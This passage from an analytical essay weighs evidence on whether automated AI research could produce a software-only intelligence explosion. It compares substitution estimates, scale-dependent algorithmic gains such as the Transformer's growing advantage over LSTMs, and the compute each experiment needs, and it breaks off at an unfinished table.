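The sceptical case relies on evidence from factories. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (early 2025) argues that research needs data as well as thought, and that laboratories get that data from experiments. Among the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both roughly three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well researchers could do without them. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of this for AI research, so it looks at other parts of the economy.

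Epoch AI's example is American manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) uses records of individual plants to estimate how easily capital and labour replace each other across the whole sector. It counts substitution inside plants and shifts of production between plants, and finds a σ of about 0.7, stable since 1970. The published version (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline since the 1970s, so the figure Epoch AI quotes is at the top of that range. With equal weights, the speed ceiling is 5 if σ is 0.7 and 2 if σ is 0.5.

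Epoch AI concludes that if σ is 0.7, any software explosion would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought could not work out where the tenfold figure comes from, but the acceleration condition gives a similar figure. At σ = 0.7, r must exceed 3.7 for progress to keep accelerating once labour has grown tenfold.

Epoch AI also points out that researchers have been automating their programming for decades, first with software libraries and later with AI tools, without causing an explosion. It concedes that this is better evidence about how research tasks depend on one another than about thought and experiments. The observation is also dated, since Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

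Epoch AI considers a software-only explosion unlikely by default, but it calls its evidence low-quality and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more.

### Why AI research might differ from a factory

Forethought accepts that a hard compute limit is possible but expects ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. One of its several reasons is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. This changes what the scarce input is and leads to a different equation.

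Economists usually estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands or more. Doubling labour raises research effort by almost the same amount under either formula, 41% under Cobb-Douglas and 38% at ρ = −0.4. But a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 32 under Cobb-Douglas and by only 4.9 at ρ = −0.4. I think this is a strong reason not to trust a ceiling of 5 taken from factory data. Nobody has tested Cobb-Douglas over such a range either, so the argument widens the uncertainty without raising the best guess much.

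The manufacturing estimates describe factories that hire more workers, but an automated laboratory would also have faster and more able ones. Forethought cites a survey in which Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best rather than its median. The median guess was six times, which exceeds the ceiling of 5 without extra compute or an AI system better than the best human.

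Eight guesses are weak evidence. The reply also works only if ability enters the equation separately from L. If a researcher who is twice as good counts as two researchers, greater ability raises L but does not change the ceiling.

Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher ρ, and Cobb-Douglas describes long-run economic growth well. Jones has suggested that this is because a sudden influx of workers is short of machines at first, but people eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in this way in days or weeks.

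The manufacturing data are compatible with this, because Oberfield and Raval deliberately separate changes in technology from firms' responses to prices, so their σ doesn't include the gains from inventing new methods. I'm less convinced that the adjustment would be quick. To move to experiments that use less compute, a laboratory has to learn which of them predict results at full scale, and it can only check that against experiments that use a lot of compute. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers who think faster can't run those checks any faster.

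Forethought, crediting Ryan Greenblatt, points out that infinitely many AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so would need no experiment compute. Compute therefore can't be an exact ceiling as the number of researchers goes to infinity. Doing the arithmetic this way has no practical use on fixed hardware, though, because an AI system performs billions of multiplications to produce each word of its reasoning.

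Forethought asks how fast software would improve if trillions of maximally capable researchers arrived today. Besides saving compute in the ways Kokotajlo and Lifland list, these researchers could optimise every piece of software and come up with much better ideas, whereas a washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson finds a ceiling below a 10-fold speed-up implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. With equal weights, ceilings of 10 and 30 correspond to a ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2.

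Forethought's estimate rests mainly on this argument, which is a judgement about the ceiling. The formula converts that ceiling into a value of ρ, and the conversion depends on α. If α is 0.67, a ceiling of 30 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 instead of −0.2. Forecasters who disagree about ρ would do better to compare the ceilings they assume.

**Other routes to better AI.** CES describes a process held back by its scarcest input. Forethought suggests that AI progress might instead depend on the best of several routes. Developers could extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools around existing models, or have models generate their own training data. If so, a compute shortage would stop progress only if it blocked every route. That seems right for the early stages, but the routes that need little compute may run out sooner, and compute would then limit progress again.

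Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Forethought says the predictions hardly differ within that range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but they diverge well before then. A thousandfold increase already gives 10 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0.

He puts the probability of a software explosion at 10–40%. To count as one, effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) must grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. A ceiling of 32 would probably not allow this. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year today and β is 0.25. Even if unlimited labour arrived on the first day, a 100,000-fold gain would take almost two years at the ceiling, because improvements get harder to find. Achieving it in one year requires a ceiling of about 60, or a ρ above roughly −0.17.

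### The slow corporation

Another way to test the claim that the ceiling is low is to imagine less labour instead of more. Chan and colleagues briefly note that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* develops the idea with three imaginary companies that use the same total compute, measured in years of work by an Nvidia H100 chip.

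| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | all at today's median | like today's, after rapid hiring | all among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should also bring a speed-up of at least 10 times, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp to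 be only a little faster has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at exactly today's level.

CES does give an explanation. The post allows for duplicated work by applying an exponent of 0.7 to the smaller change in headcount and 0.3 to the larger one. Each step then changes effective labour by a factor of about 160, leaving quality aside. With equal weights at NormalCorp, the formula predicts:

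| ρ | SlowCorp is slower by | AutomatedCorp is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 times | 13 times |
| −0.2 | 24 times | 7 times |
| −0.4 | 39 times | 4 times |

A low ceiling implies that SlowCorp would do worse than under Cobb-Douglas. Agreeing that fewer or slower researchers would be a disaster is therefore no evidence against a ceiling.

The post illustrates this objection with a comparison to farming. A farm with a hundredth of its water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the water hardly helps. The post argues that AI research has no such narrow balance between its inputs. It gives the example of aliens 50 times slower than humans, who could run the same thought experiment and wrongly conclude that labour beyond their own level is of little use.

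The aliens would have some evidence, though, because they would have little reason to want more chips. At ρ = −0.4, with 160 times less effective labour, 1% more compute would raise their research effort by only 0.12%. Real laboratories, by contrast, spend more than half of their research budgets on compute, if OpenAI's 2024 figures are typical.

The historical growth in compute is a better argument against a low ceiling. According to the post, the compute used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. If the workforce grew a thousandfold, compute per researcher grew at least 10,000-fold. At ρ = −0.4, the ratio of compute spending to salaries should have fallen to a fortieth of its 2012 level. For compute to take 60% of research budgets now, it would have had to take about 98% in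 2012. That seems implausible, since AlexNet's developers trained it on two consumer graphics cards. Even a ρ of −0.2 implies a 2012 share of about 90%.

This is strong evidence against a low ceiling set by *raw compute*. The evidence is weaker if better tools made each researcher far more productive, because effective labour then grew faster than headcount. It is also weaker if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, as a commenter on the post objects. That number may barely have risen, because the largest training runs grew along with total compute.

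Other commenters doubt that SlowCorp's tenfold slowdown is a good guide to AutomatedCorp's speed-up. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and no established way of using them, because today's methods developed around a very different ratio. A company that had always had so little labour would have automated its experiments long ago and would do better. Part of SlowCorp's slowdown therefore comes from the sudden change, and AutomatedCorp, which has plenty of time to adapt, wouldn't get a matching benefit from the opposite change.

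Another commenter expects a speed-up nearer 10 than 20, because a thousand research groups may find the same 20 insights 50 times over. One reply is that most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. Even with a duplication exponent as low as 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would speed up research about fivefold, on top of the 50-fold gain from faster thinking.

### A limit on labour alone

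CES is symmetric. If ρ is negative, unlimited compute with a fixed workforce also runs into a ceiling, and that is the half of the formula that fits the history of AI worst. A proposal from the debate over these ceilings drops the symmetry:

F = K^α·h(L)

Here h(L) equals 1 today and rises with labour, but never exceeds some maximum H. More compute always helps, but more labour can multiply progress by at most H^λ, however much compute there is.

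One possible reason is that a company with more chips can run the same experiments at a larger scale without adding staff. At some point nobody can improve the design of those experiments, and researchers would learn less by replacing them with many small ones. Compute could then grow ten-million-fold without losing its value, while an automated workforce would still bring only a modest gain.

For a laboratory with fixed compute, both formulas put a ceiling on what extra researchers can add, and once that ceiling is reached, progress accelerates only if β is negative. The formulas differ when compute, K, grows. Under CES, ten times the compute raises the ceiling on research effort tenfold and makes extra researchers useful again. Under the asymmetric form, more compute speeds up progress but does not make extra researchers any more useful, so a company that kept doubling both its chips and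 its staff would eventually gain nothing from the added staff.

That implication is strange but not absurd if researchers can learn nothing about huge models from tiny experiments. The size of H is harder to settle, because the formula gives no reason for it to be 5 rather than 500, and a low value again implies that today's researchers are close to the limit of what thought can contribute.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

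The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from December 2025, keeps a ceiling on one part of research and lets another part rise past it. It is a successor to the model behind *AI 2027*, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it. The model first combines coding labour and experiment compute into "experiment throughput", X:

X = [α·(K^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)·(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ at about −0.155

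L covers only coding labour here. The exponents represent diminishing returns to each input, so ten times the compute counts as 4.5 times and ten times the coding labour as 3.2 times. The 0.65 exponent on compute matters only when compute changes. With K fixed and equal weights, a thousandfold increase in coding labour raises throughput about 4.5-fold. If ρ were zero, throughput would rise 5.6-fold, so over this range the exponent on labour limits throughput much more than the negative ρ does.

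There is little evidence for a negative ρ. METR reports that the plausible range for the AI Futures Model's ρ includes zero, and that the model's developers kept it negative to rule out infinite progress from infinite compute. The developers are also very unsure about the ceiling, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour.

The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, T, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments:

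dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·T·X

T measures how much a laboratory gets out of each experiment, so it doesn't run into the ceiling on X. Among people, the model gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the taste of the median. For AI systems, taste rises as a power of effective compute. With hardware fixed, T therefore grows as A^m, where m is the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of A. Suppose coding labour has already pushed X to its ceiling. The equation then becomes

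growth rate of A = k·A^(m−β)

and progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The model's developers call this a taste-only singularity. It is how the model can produce an explosion with σ below 1 and β above zero, which Whitfill and Wu's equation rules out. It also gives a precise form to Forethought's point about smarter workers. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the developers, chose, the condition holds in 38% of simulations.

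It is unclear whether taste can grow like this. The model extrapolates from differences between people, so an AI system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get roughly 45 times as much out of each experiment. Nobody knows whether ideas that good exist. The model limits taste, but only well beyond the human range. Chan and colleagues note that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, so taste is not beyond automation.

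A more basic objection is that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and what they have learned goes out of date as methods change. If AI systems need a steady supply of new results to maintain good judgement, T depends on X, and a shortage of compute limits both.

The model may also be too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the possibility that laboratories will move towards research that needs little compute. Its simulations, in which compute keeps growing, give a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation. Lifland raises this to 30%, partly because of that omission and partly because AI could speed up hardware production.

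## Compute as a multiplier on the value of ideas already found

In both the Cobb-Douglas and CES forms, researchers share a fixed stock of chips, so each extra researcher leaves less for the others. Compute might instead matter because it makes existing ideas more valuable, which two different equations can represent. In the *discovery multiplier*, more compute makes existing ideas more useful for finding new ones. In the *payoff multiplier*, more compute increases the savings from using existing ideas to train a model. The experimental evidence concerns the payoff multiplier.

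### The discovery multiplier

In Jones's equation, the factor A^(1−β) represents the effect of past ideas on the search for new ones. The discovery multiplier puts compute inside that factor:

dA/dt = θ·(K^s·A)^(1−β)·L^λ

The exponent s measures how strongly compute raises the value of the existing stock. Multiplying out the bracket gives

dA/dt = θ·K^(s(1−β))·A^(1−β)·L^λ

If K stays fixed, K^(s(1−β)) is a constant. It shifts the level of progress, as a larger θ would, but doesn't change how progress responds to researchers. N times as many researchers therefore speed progress up by a factor of N^λ, as if research needed no compute, and the condition for continued acceleration is again r > 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, compute's share reduces the exponent on researchers to (1−α)λ. With λ = 0.5 and α = 2/3, a thousandfold increase in labour then speeds progress up 3.2-fold instead of 32-fold.

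The gap between 32 and 3.2 arises because the discovery multiplier treats compute like a theorem, which many researchers can use at once. Two researchers can't run different experiments on the same fully occupied chip. The equation therefore omits the very long queue that would form if a laboratory had a thousand times the researchers and the same cluster.

It also gives absurd results when β is above 1. The pace of discovery varies with K^(s(1−β)). If s is 0.4 and β is 0.5, doubling compute speeds up discovery by 15%, which is reasonable. At β = 1, compute has no effect. Above 1, the exponent is negative and buying chips slows research down. Jones estimated a β of about 3 for the US economy, which would mean that doubling compute cuts the rate of discovery by 43%. Software may have the same problem. Epoch AI's central estimate for computer chess, an r of 0.83, implies a β of 1.2 if λ is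 1, so doubling compute would slow progress by about 5%.

The absurdity arises because A^(1−β) combines two effects of past ideas, which help researchers find more but cannot be found again. When β is above 1, the loss of easy ideas outweighs the help. With K inside the bracket, buying chips has the same effect in the equation as using up more easy ideas. Giving compute its own positive exponent outside the bracket would fix this. The equation would then have a Cobb-Douglas form in which the exponents on compute and labour no longer have to add up to λ, and researchers would still never compete for chips.

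### The payoff multiplier

The payoff multiplier leaves compute out of the search. Researchers add to a stock of ideas, B, by thinking:

dB/dt = θ·B^(1−β)·L^λ

A developer then uses those ideas in a training run of size C, and the efficiency that anyone can measure is

M = B·C^s

C is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and replaces K in the earlier shorthand A = B·K^α. A single large run can use every idea in the stock at once, so compute doesn't have to be divided among them.

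When s is zero, a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. When s is positive, the same method cuts the compute for the large model by more than half. Researchers call such a method a scale-dependent improvement. They measure its value by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance.

In a product of powers, growth rates add:

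growth of M = growth of B + s·growth of C

If B grows steadily, its growth rate is λ/β times that of labour, by the same argument as for A in Jones's equation. So

growth of M = (λ/β)·growth of L + s·growth of C

Suppose s is 0.4, training compute grows fourfold a year, and nobody has any new ideas. Measured efficiency still rises by a factor of 4^0.4, or about 1.7, every year. Someone who compares each year's models with a fixed older method would see rapid algorithmic progress and might credit it to researchers, although developers have only trained the same design at larger scales. If training compute stops growing, this part of progress stops at once, though the gains already made remain.

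N times as many researchers still find new ideas N^λ times as fast, but this speeds up only part of what used to count as progress. If half of measured progress came from scaling, a thousandfold increase in labour with λ at 0.5 would make M grow 16 times as fast as before, rather than 32. For the same reason, an estimate of r that credits all of M's growth to researchers is too high.

C can still rise when the stock of chips is fixed, because a laboratory can move chips from other work into its largest run. OpenAI's released models accounted for about a tenth of its research and development compute spending in 2024, so putting all of that compute into one run would raise C about tenfold and M about 2.5-fold. OpenAI could do this only once, and it would have no compute left for experiments.

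### How the Transformer's advantage grows

The main evidence for a positive s comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier statistical study of several hundred language models had concluded that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of past progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues rebuilt older methods and compared them with newer ones at several sizes.

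Their most important comparison is between the LSTM and the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before. A Transformer, the design that replaced it from 2017, can look back directly at every earlier word in a passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They then measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word.

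The paper exists in an original and a revised text, with somewhat different figures for the Transformer's gain:

| Scale of the Transformer's training | Original text | Revised text | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^15 operations | 6.3 | 7.9 | measured |
| About 3×10^16 operations | 26 | 29 | measured |
| Typical of notable models in 2017 | 91 | 77 | extrapolated |
| Typical of notable models in 2023 | 725 | 352 | extrapolated, early Transformer recipe |

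In the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM's loss falls as C^(−0.067) and a Transformer's as C^(−0.093), after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, which grows as C^0.39. So s is about 0.39 for this one change, and tenfold more training compute makes the advantage about 2.5 times as large.

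The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify is a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A rule published in 2020, named after Jared Kaplan, put most of any increase in compute into model size. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases size and text about equally. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two rules by calculation, without training models. They assumed the published Chinchilla formula for loss was correct, calculated the loss under Kaplan's division, and worked out how much compute the Chinchilla rule would need to match it. The two rules are about equally efficient at 10^20 operations. The Chinchilla rule is 3.7 times as efficient at the 2023 scale, and the same formula makes it roughly 45 times as efficient at 10^25. This gain grows with scale even though it comes from a single correction. It is also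 hypothetical, because it is unclear which rule many developers were following before 2022.

### Many small improvements

The remaining changes were small. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer and reversed one later improvement at a time, a method called ablation. Rescaling a layer's numbers before the layer instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87. Using the optimiser AdamW instead of plain gradient descent gave 1.67. The schedule for lowering the learning rate during training made less than a 5% difference.

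The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates predicts that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at the smallest scale, but the measured figure is 7.9. A Transformer without the post-2017 changes to its components improves with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so these changes don't become more valuable in larger runs.

In the revised text, the changes together give a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at the 2023 scale. The early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla for 3.7 and all the scale-independent changes for about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes, the early Transformer and Chinchilla, make up 88% of the total.

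That percentage depends on a long extrapolation, from LSTM runs that stopped below 10^17 operations in the original text to the 2023 scale of about 10^22. The revision halved the Transformer's gain at that scale, which shows how sensitive the result is. LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, since developers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, a standard setting that disables random parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9, and other neglected settings could matter as much.

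The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also find that some improvements help small models while the benefits of others emerge only as compute increases. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its benefit was not obvious. It later became important in much larger models.

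### Progress at a fixed scale

For forecasts with fixed hardware, the relevant number is how much progress would have happened if training runs had not grown. The original paper by Gundlach and colleagues puts the total efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold relative to LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that the same changes improve efficiency only 155-fold in a run of 10^18 operations. Spread over eight years, the first figure implies that efficiency doubles about every 7 months, and the second about every 13 months.

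Both doubling times depend on the starting date. The reference method is a type of LSTM available in 2012, and counting from that year gives about 11 and 21 months instead. The ratio between them stays close to two, so "about half as fast at fixed compute" is a more robust summary than either doubling time.

Even a doubling time of 13 months may overstate the researchers' contribution. Forethought points out that nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which is already very valuable at 10^18 operations. The scale-independent changes alone, a factor of 2.6, would mean one doubling in about six years. That figure leaves out better training data and better ways of splitting text into units, because Gundlach and colleagues considered the available estimates too uncertain. Including both at the values they cite (up to 3 for data and 1.68 for text splitting) would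 shorten the doubling time to a little over two years.

Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each word, are the largest item in the factor of 2.6 but probably don't belong there. Gundlach and colleagues assign them a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites one paper that finds a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations and another that finds 20 at 10^20, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. A comment on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the research, suggests that other comparisons found smaller gains because they gave both designs the same amount of text, when mixture-of-experts models need several times as much for each parameter in use. If mixture-of-experts counts as scale-dependent, the factor for scale-independent changes falls to about 1.3.

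Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. By the calculation in the original text, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same series doesn't improve at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate a steady historical trend without learning how much better next year's methods will be than today's.

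Other measurements suggest much faster progress at a fixed scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. Neither the switch from LSTMs to Transformers nor scaling contributed to this gain, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the runs were getting smaller. However, training time also falls when programmers make better use of each chip, which does not reduce the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, have contributed perhaps a factor of ten. Both figures can be right if much of the 700-fold gain came from engineering and data.

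In another comparison, Epoch AI sets OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b against GPT-3, which used about as much training compute five years earlier. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Epoch AI converts the difference into an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year. Even the low end of that range is slightly faster than a 155-fold gain over eight years. Exam scores also reflect better data and further training, which a count of architectural changes leaves out, so the result does not contradict the LSTM experiments, but it makes it hard to believe that software progress at a fixed scale has been close to zero.

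### What researchers could still find with frozen compute

On a pessimistic reading, if roughly half of past progress came from scaling, a laboratory with frozen compute starts at half the speed, and the improvements that never depended on scale were mostly small. One commenter on the forum post concludes that a software-only explosion is unlikely, or would at least be slow.

Another reading of the same numbers leads to the opposite conclusion. If two changes produced 91% of the progress, as the original text found, nobody can say what a third would do. Forethought extends this by arguing that the pool of ideas changes, because every increase in training scale makes some previously useless methods worthwhile. Researchers have had years to explore the methods that work at 10^18 operations, but much less time with those that only help at 10^27. The disappointing record at small scales is then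 a poor guide to what remains to be found at large ones.

Suppose a new architecture breaks even with the Transformer at 10^21 operations, and its advantage grows as C^0.39. The advantage is a factor of 2.5 in a run of 10^22 operations and more than 200 in a run of 10^27. A laboratory that already trains at the larger scale would get this gain as soon as it found and adopted the architecture. Freezing compute stops old ideas from becoming more valuable, but a new idea still has its full value at today's scale. Large runs may also make such ideas easier to notice, although it is disputed whether small experiments can reveal them.

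None of this shows that such an architecture exists. If the pool of ideas at a given scale is limited, automated researchers would exhaust it too, and a large burst of progress would be followed by a slowdown. In the equation, if C were frozen after a long period of growth, researchers would start with many unexplored ideas, but β would rise as those ran out. Forethought therefore treats scale dependence as part of a plausible argument for or against a software explosion, depending on the forecaster's other beliefs.

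Cunningham and colleagues consider a harsher possibility. In the notation used here, with suitable units, they replace M = B·C^s with

M = min(B, C)

New ideas then help only while B is below C. Once the stock of ideas exceeds what the available training compute can use, further ideas add nothing until C grows. A million automated researchers would raise M to C and no further. This is meant as an extreme case, not an estimate. The LSTM experiments support a gain that rises with scale, but they don't show a scale at which further ideas stop helping.

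They also give a reason why frozen compute might not be so damaging. Companies have been scaling up for more than a decade, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. The low value of past scale-independent improvements would then partly reflect how little effort went into finding them. The 700-fold reduction for GPT-2 suggests that researchers can find large savings at a modest scale when they aim for them.

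In July 2026, automated researchers were not yet good at sustaining this kind of search. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements at little cost at first, but their progress nearly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. This is evidence about the agents of that time more than about the supply of ideas, since people could still find improvements the agents missed.

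### Epoch AI's assessment

Anson Ho weighed this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. His estimate includes gains from training after the main run, which most earlier estimates barely cover. Many forecasts of a software explosion had assumed threefold a year. With nothing else changed, the higher rate would roughly double estimates of r and make an explosion more likely.

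Ho thinks scale dependence works in the other direction. To his knowledge, no existing model of a software explosion explicitly treated growing training runs as a source of software progress, so these models may attribute far too much of that progress to researchers. He also notes that methods with large benefits at today's scale are probably hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them. Overall, he considers an explosion less likely than he used to, but he does not think the compute bottleneck is strong enough to rule one out. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%.

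The two halves of this assessment don't fit together perfectly, because the faster software progress is, the smaller the share of it this effect can explain. With s at 0.39 and training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, scaling the Transformer contributes a factor of about 1.7 a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is half of a threefold annual gain but only about a quarter of a tenfold one. Ho himself points out that capabilities improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scaling does.

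Better data could be a way around the compute bottleneck, but it sometimes takes compute to produce. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual accounting counts only the small model's training, so part of the apparent software gain comes from compute used earlier on the teacher. Some data improvements also fade with scale. Forethought cites a paper that finds that filtering out poor text helps when compute is scarce but hurts when it is abundant.

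### The gap in post-training

All the scaling experiments with LSTMs and Transformers concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from what developers do afterwards, especially reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. On some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models trained this way performed about as well as conventional models with ten times the pre-training compute. Nobody has published a curve showing how that gain changes with scale.

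There are reasons to expect post-training methods to help more at larger scale. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought cites work in which small models level off at much lower performance than larger models trained for longer. It considers it likely that the most important post-training methods depend strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. A clean experiment would be difficult because post-training comes after many other choices about data and training, and because its main benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure.

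The overall speed of post-training progress is unknown because companies publish little about the compute they use for it. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year without explaining it. If post-training gains depend on larger models and longer training, freezing compute would slow them, as it slows pre-training gains. If they come mainly from better practice problems and better ways of checking answers, automated researchers could keep producing them on the chips a laboratory already has, which Ho regards as a possible route to a software explosion.

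## A minimum amount of compute for each experiment

A larger training run makes a finished idea more valuable, but a laboratory first has to find out which ideas work. An experiment can be too small to show this. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many large language models use, encodes each word's position in a passage. *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025) found that RoPE brought no improvement in very small models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested it in models of about 50 million parameters, where it nearly halved the training needed to reach a given loss. The two papers also used different training data, but a laboratory that had relied on the smaller test would have dropped a good idea.

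If each experiment needs a minimum amount of compute, a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments at once. Forethought treats this limit as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion.

### Counting experiments

Let m be the smallest amount of compute with which an experiment teaches anything useful. A laboratory with experiment compute K can then run at most

n = K/m

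experiments. The sharp cut-off is a simplification, since a slightly smaller experiment would surely teach something. But information has to fall off steeply at some size. If half-sized experiments always gave more than half the information, a laboratory would gain by splitting each experiment in two, then splitting again, until it trained nothing but tiny models.

Take a laboratory that can spend 10^26 operations on experiments in a year and faces a minimum of 10^23. It can run 1,000 experiments. If each one takes a researcher a month to design, run and analyse, 84 people can handle them all. With a million automated researchers, the laboratory would still run 1,000 experiments. As an equation,

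F = q·min(L/ℓ, K/m)

where ℓ is the labour that one experiment requires and q is how much the laboratory learns from an average experiment. Once there are enough researchers to run everything the chips allow, more of them can help only by choosing better experiments, which raises q, or by finding ways to learn from smaller ones, which lowers m. In the AI Futures Model, research taste has the same role as q.

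Suppose 1% of experiments lead to a useful improvement. The table shows how many improvements the laboratory finds in a year if it chooses experiments better or if the minimum compute per experiment falls.

| Minimum size | Experiments | Improvements at 1% success | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10^22 operations | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

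A tenfold higher success rate is worth as much as a tenfold smaller minimum. But the success rate can't exceed 100%, so a laboratory that starts at 1% can gain at most a factor of 100 from choosing experiments better, unless its successful ideas also become more valuable. The minimum has no such obvious limit, and could fall by a factor of a thousand or a million if small models turned out to be informative enough.

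### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Tom Davidson argues in his research note for Forethought that the scarce input is the number of experiments rather than compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train a model of a given capability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability with the same chips.

A sceptic can answer that experiments on last year's models don't help with next year's. As the best models improve, informative experiments may have to involve better models too. A single exponent, δ, can represent both positions. A laboratory has A·K of effective compute for experiments. Let the smallest informative experiment require m·A^δ of effective compute. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of experiments:

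E = K·A^(1−δ)/m

When A rises by 1%, the smallest informative experiment grows by δ%. If δ is 0, a model of fixed capability remains informative forever, and the number of experiments grows as fast as software improves. If δ is 1, experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, which cancels the whole gain from better software. A value below 0 would mean that researchers learn to draw conclusions from less and less capable models.

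To find the condition for an explosion, suppose that automation has supplied more labour than the experiments can use. E then limits research effort, and with q constant, Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·(K·A^(1−δ)/m)^λ

With K and m fixed, collecting the powers of A gives

growth rate of A = k·A^((1−δ)λ−β)

Progress accelerates if (1−δ)·λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1/(1−δ). Tadepalli's condition for efficiency has the same form, with the responsiveness of AI labour in place of 1−δ. The next table shows the effect of raising A a hundredfold, starting from the laboratory with 1,000 experiments.

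| δ | Experiments after a 100-fold rise in A | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
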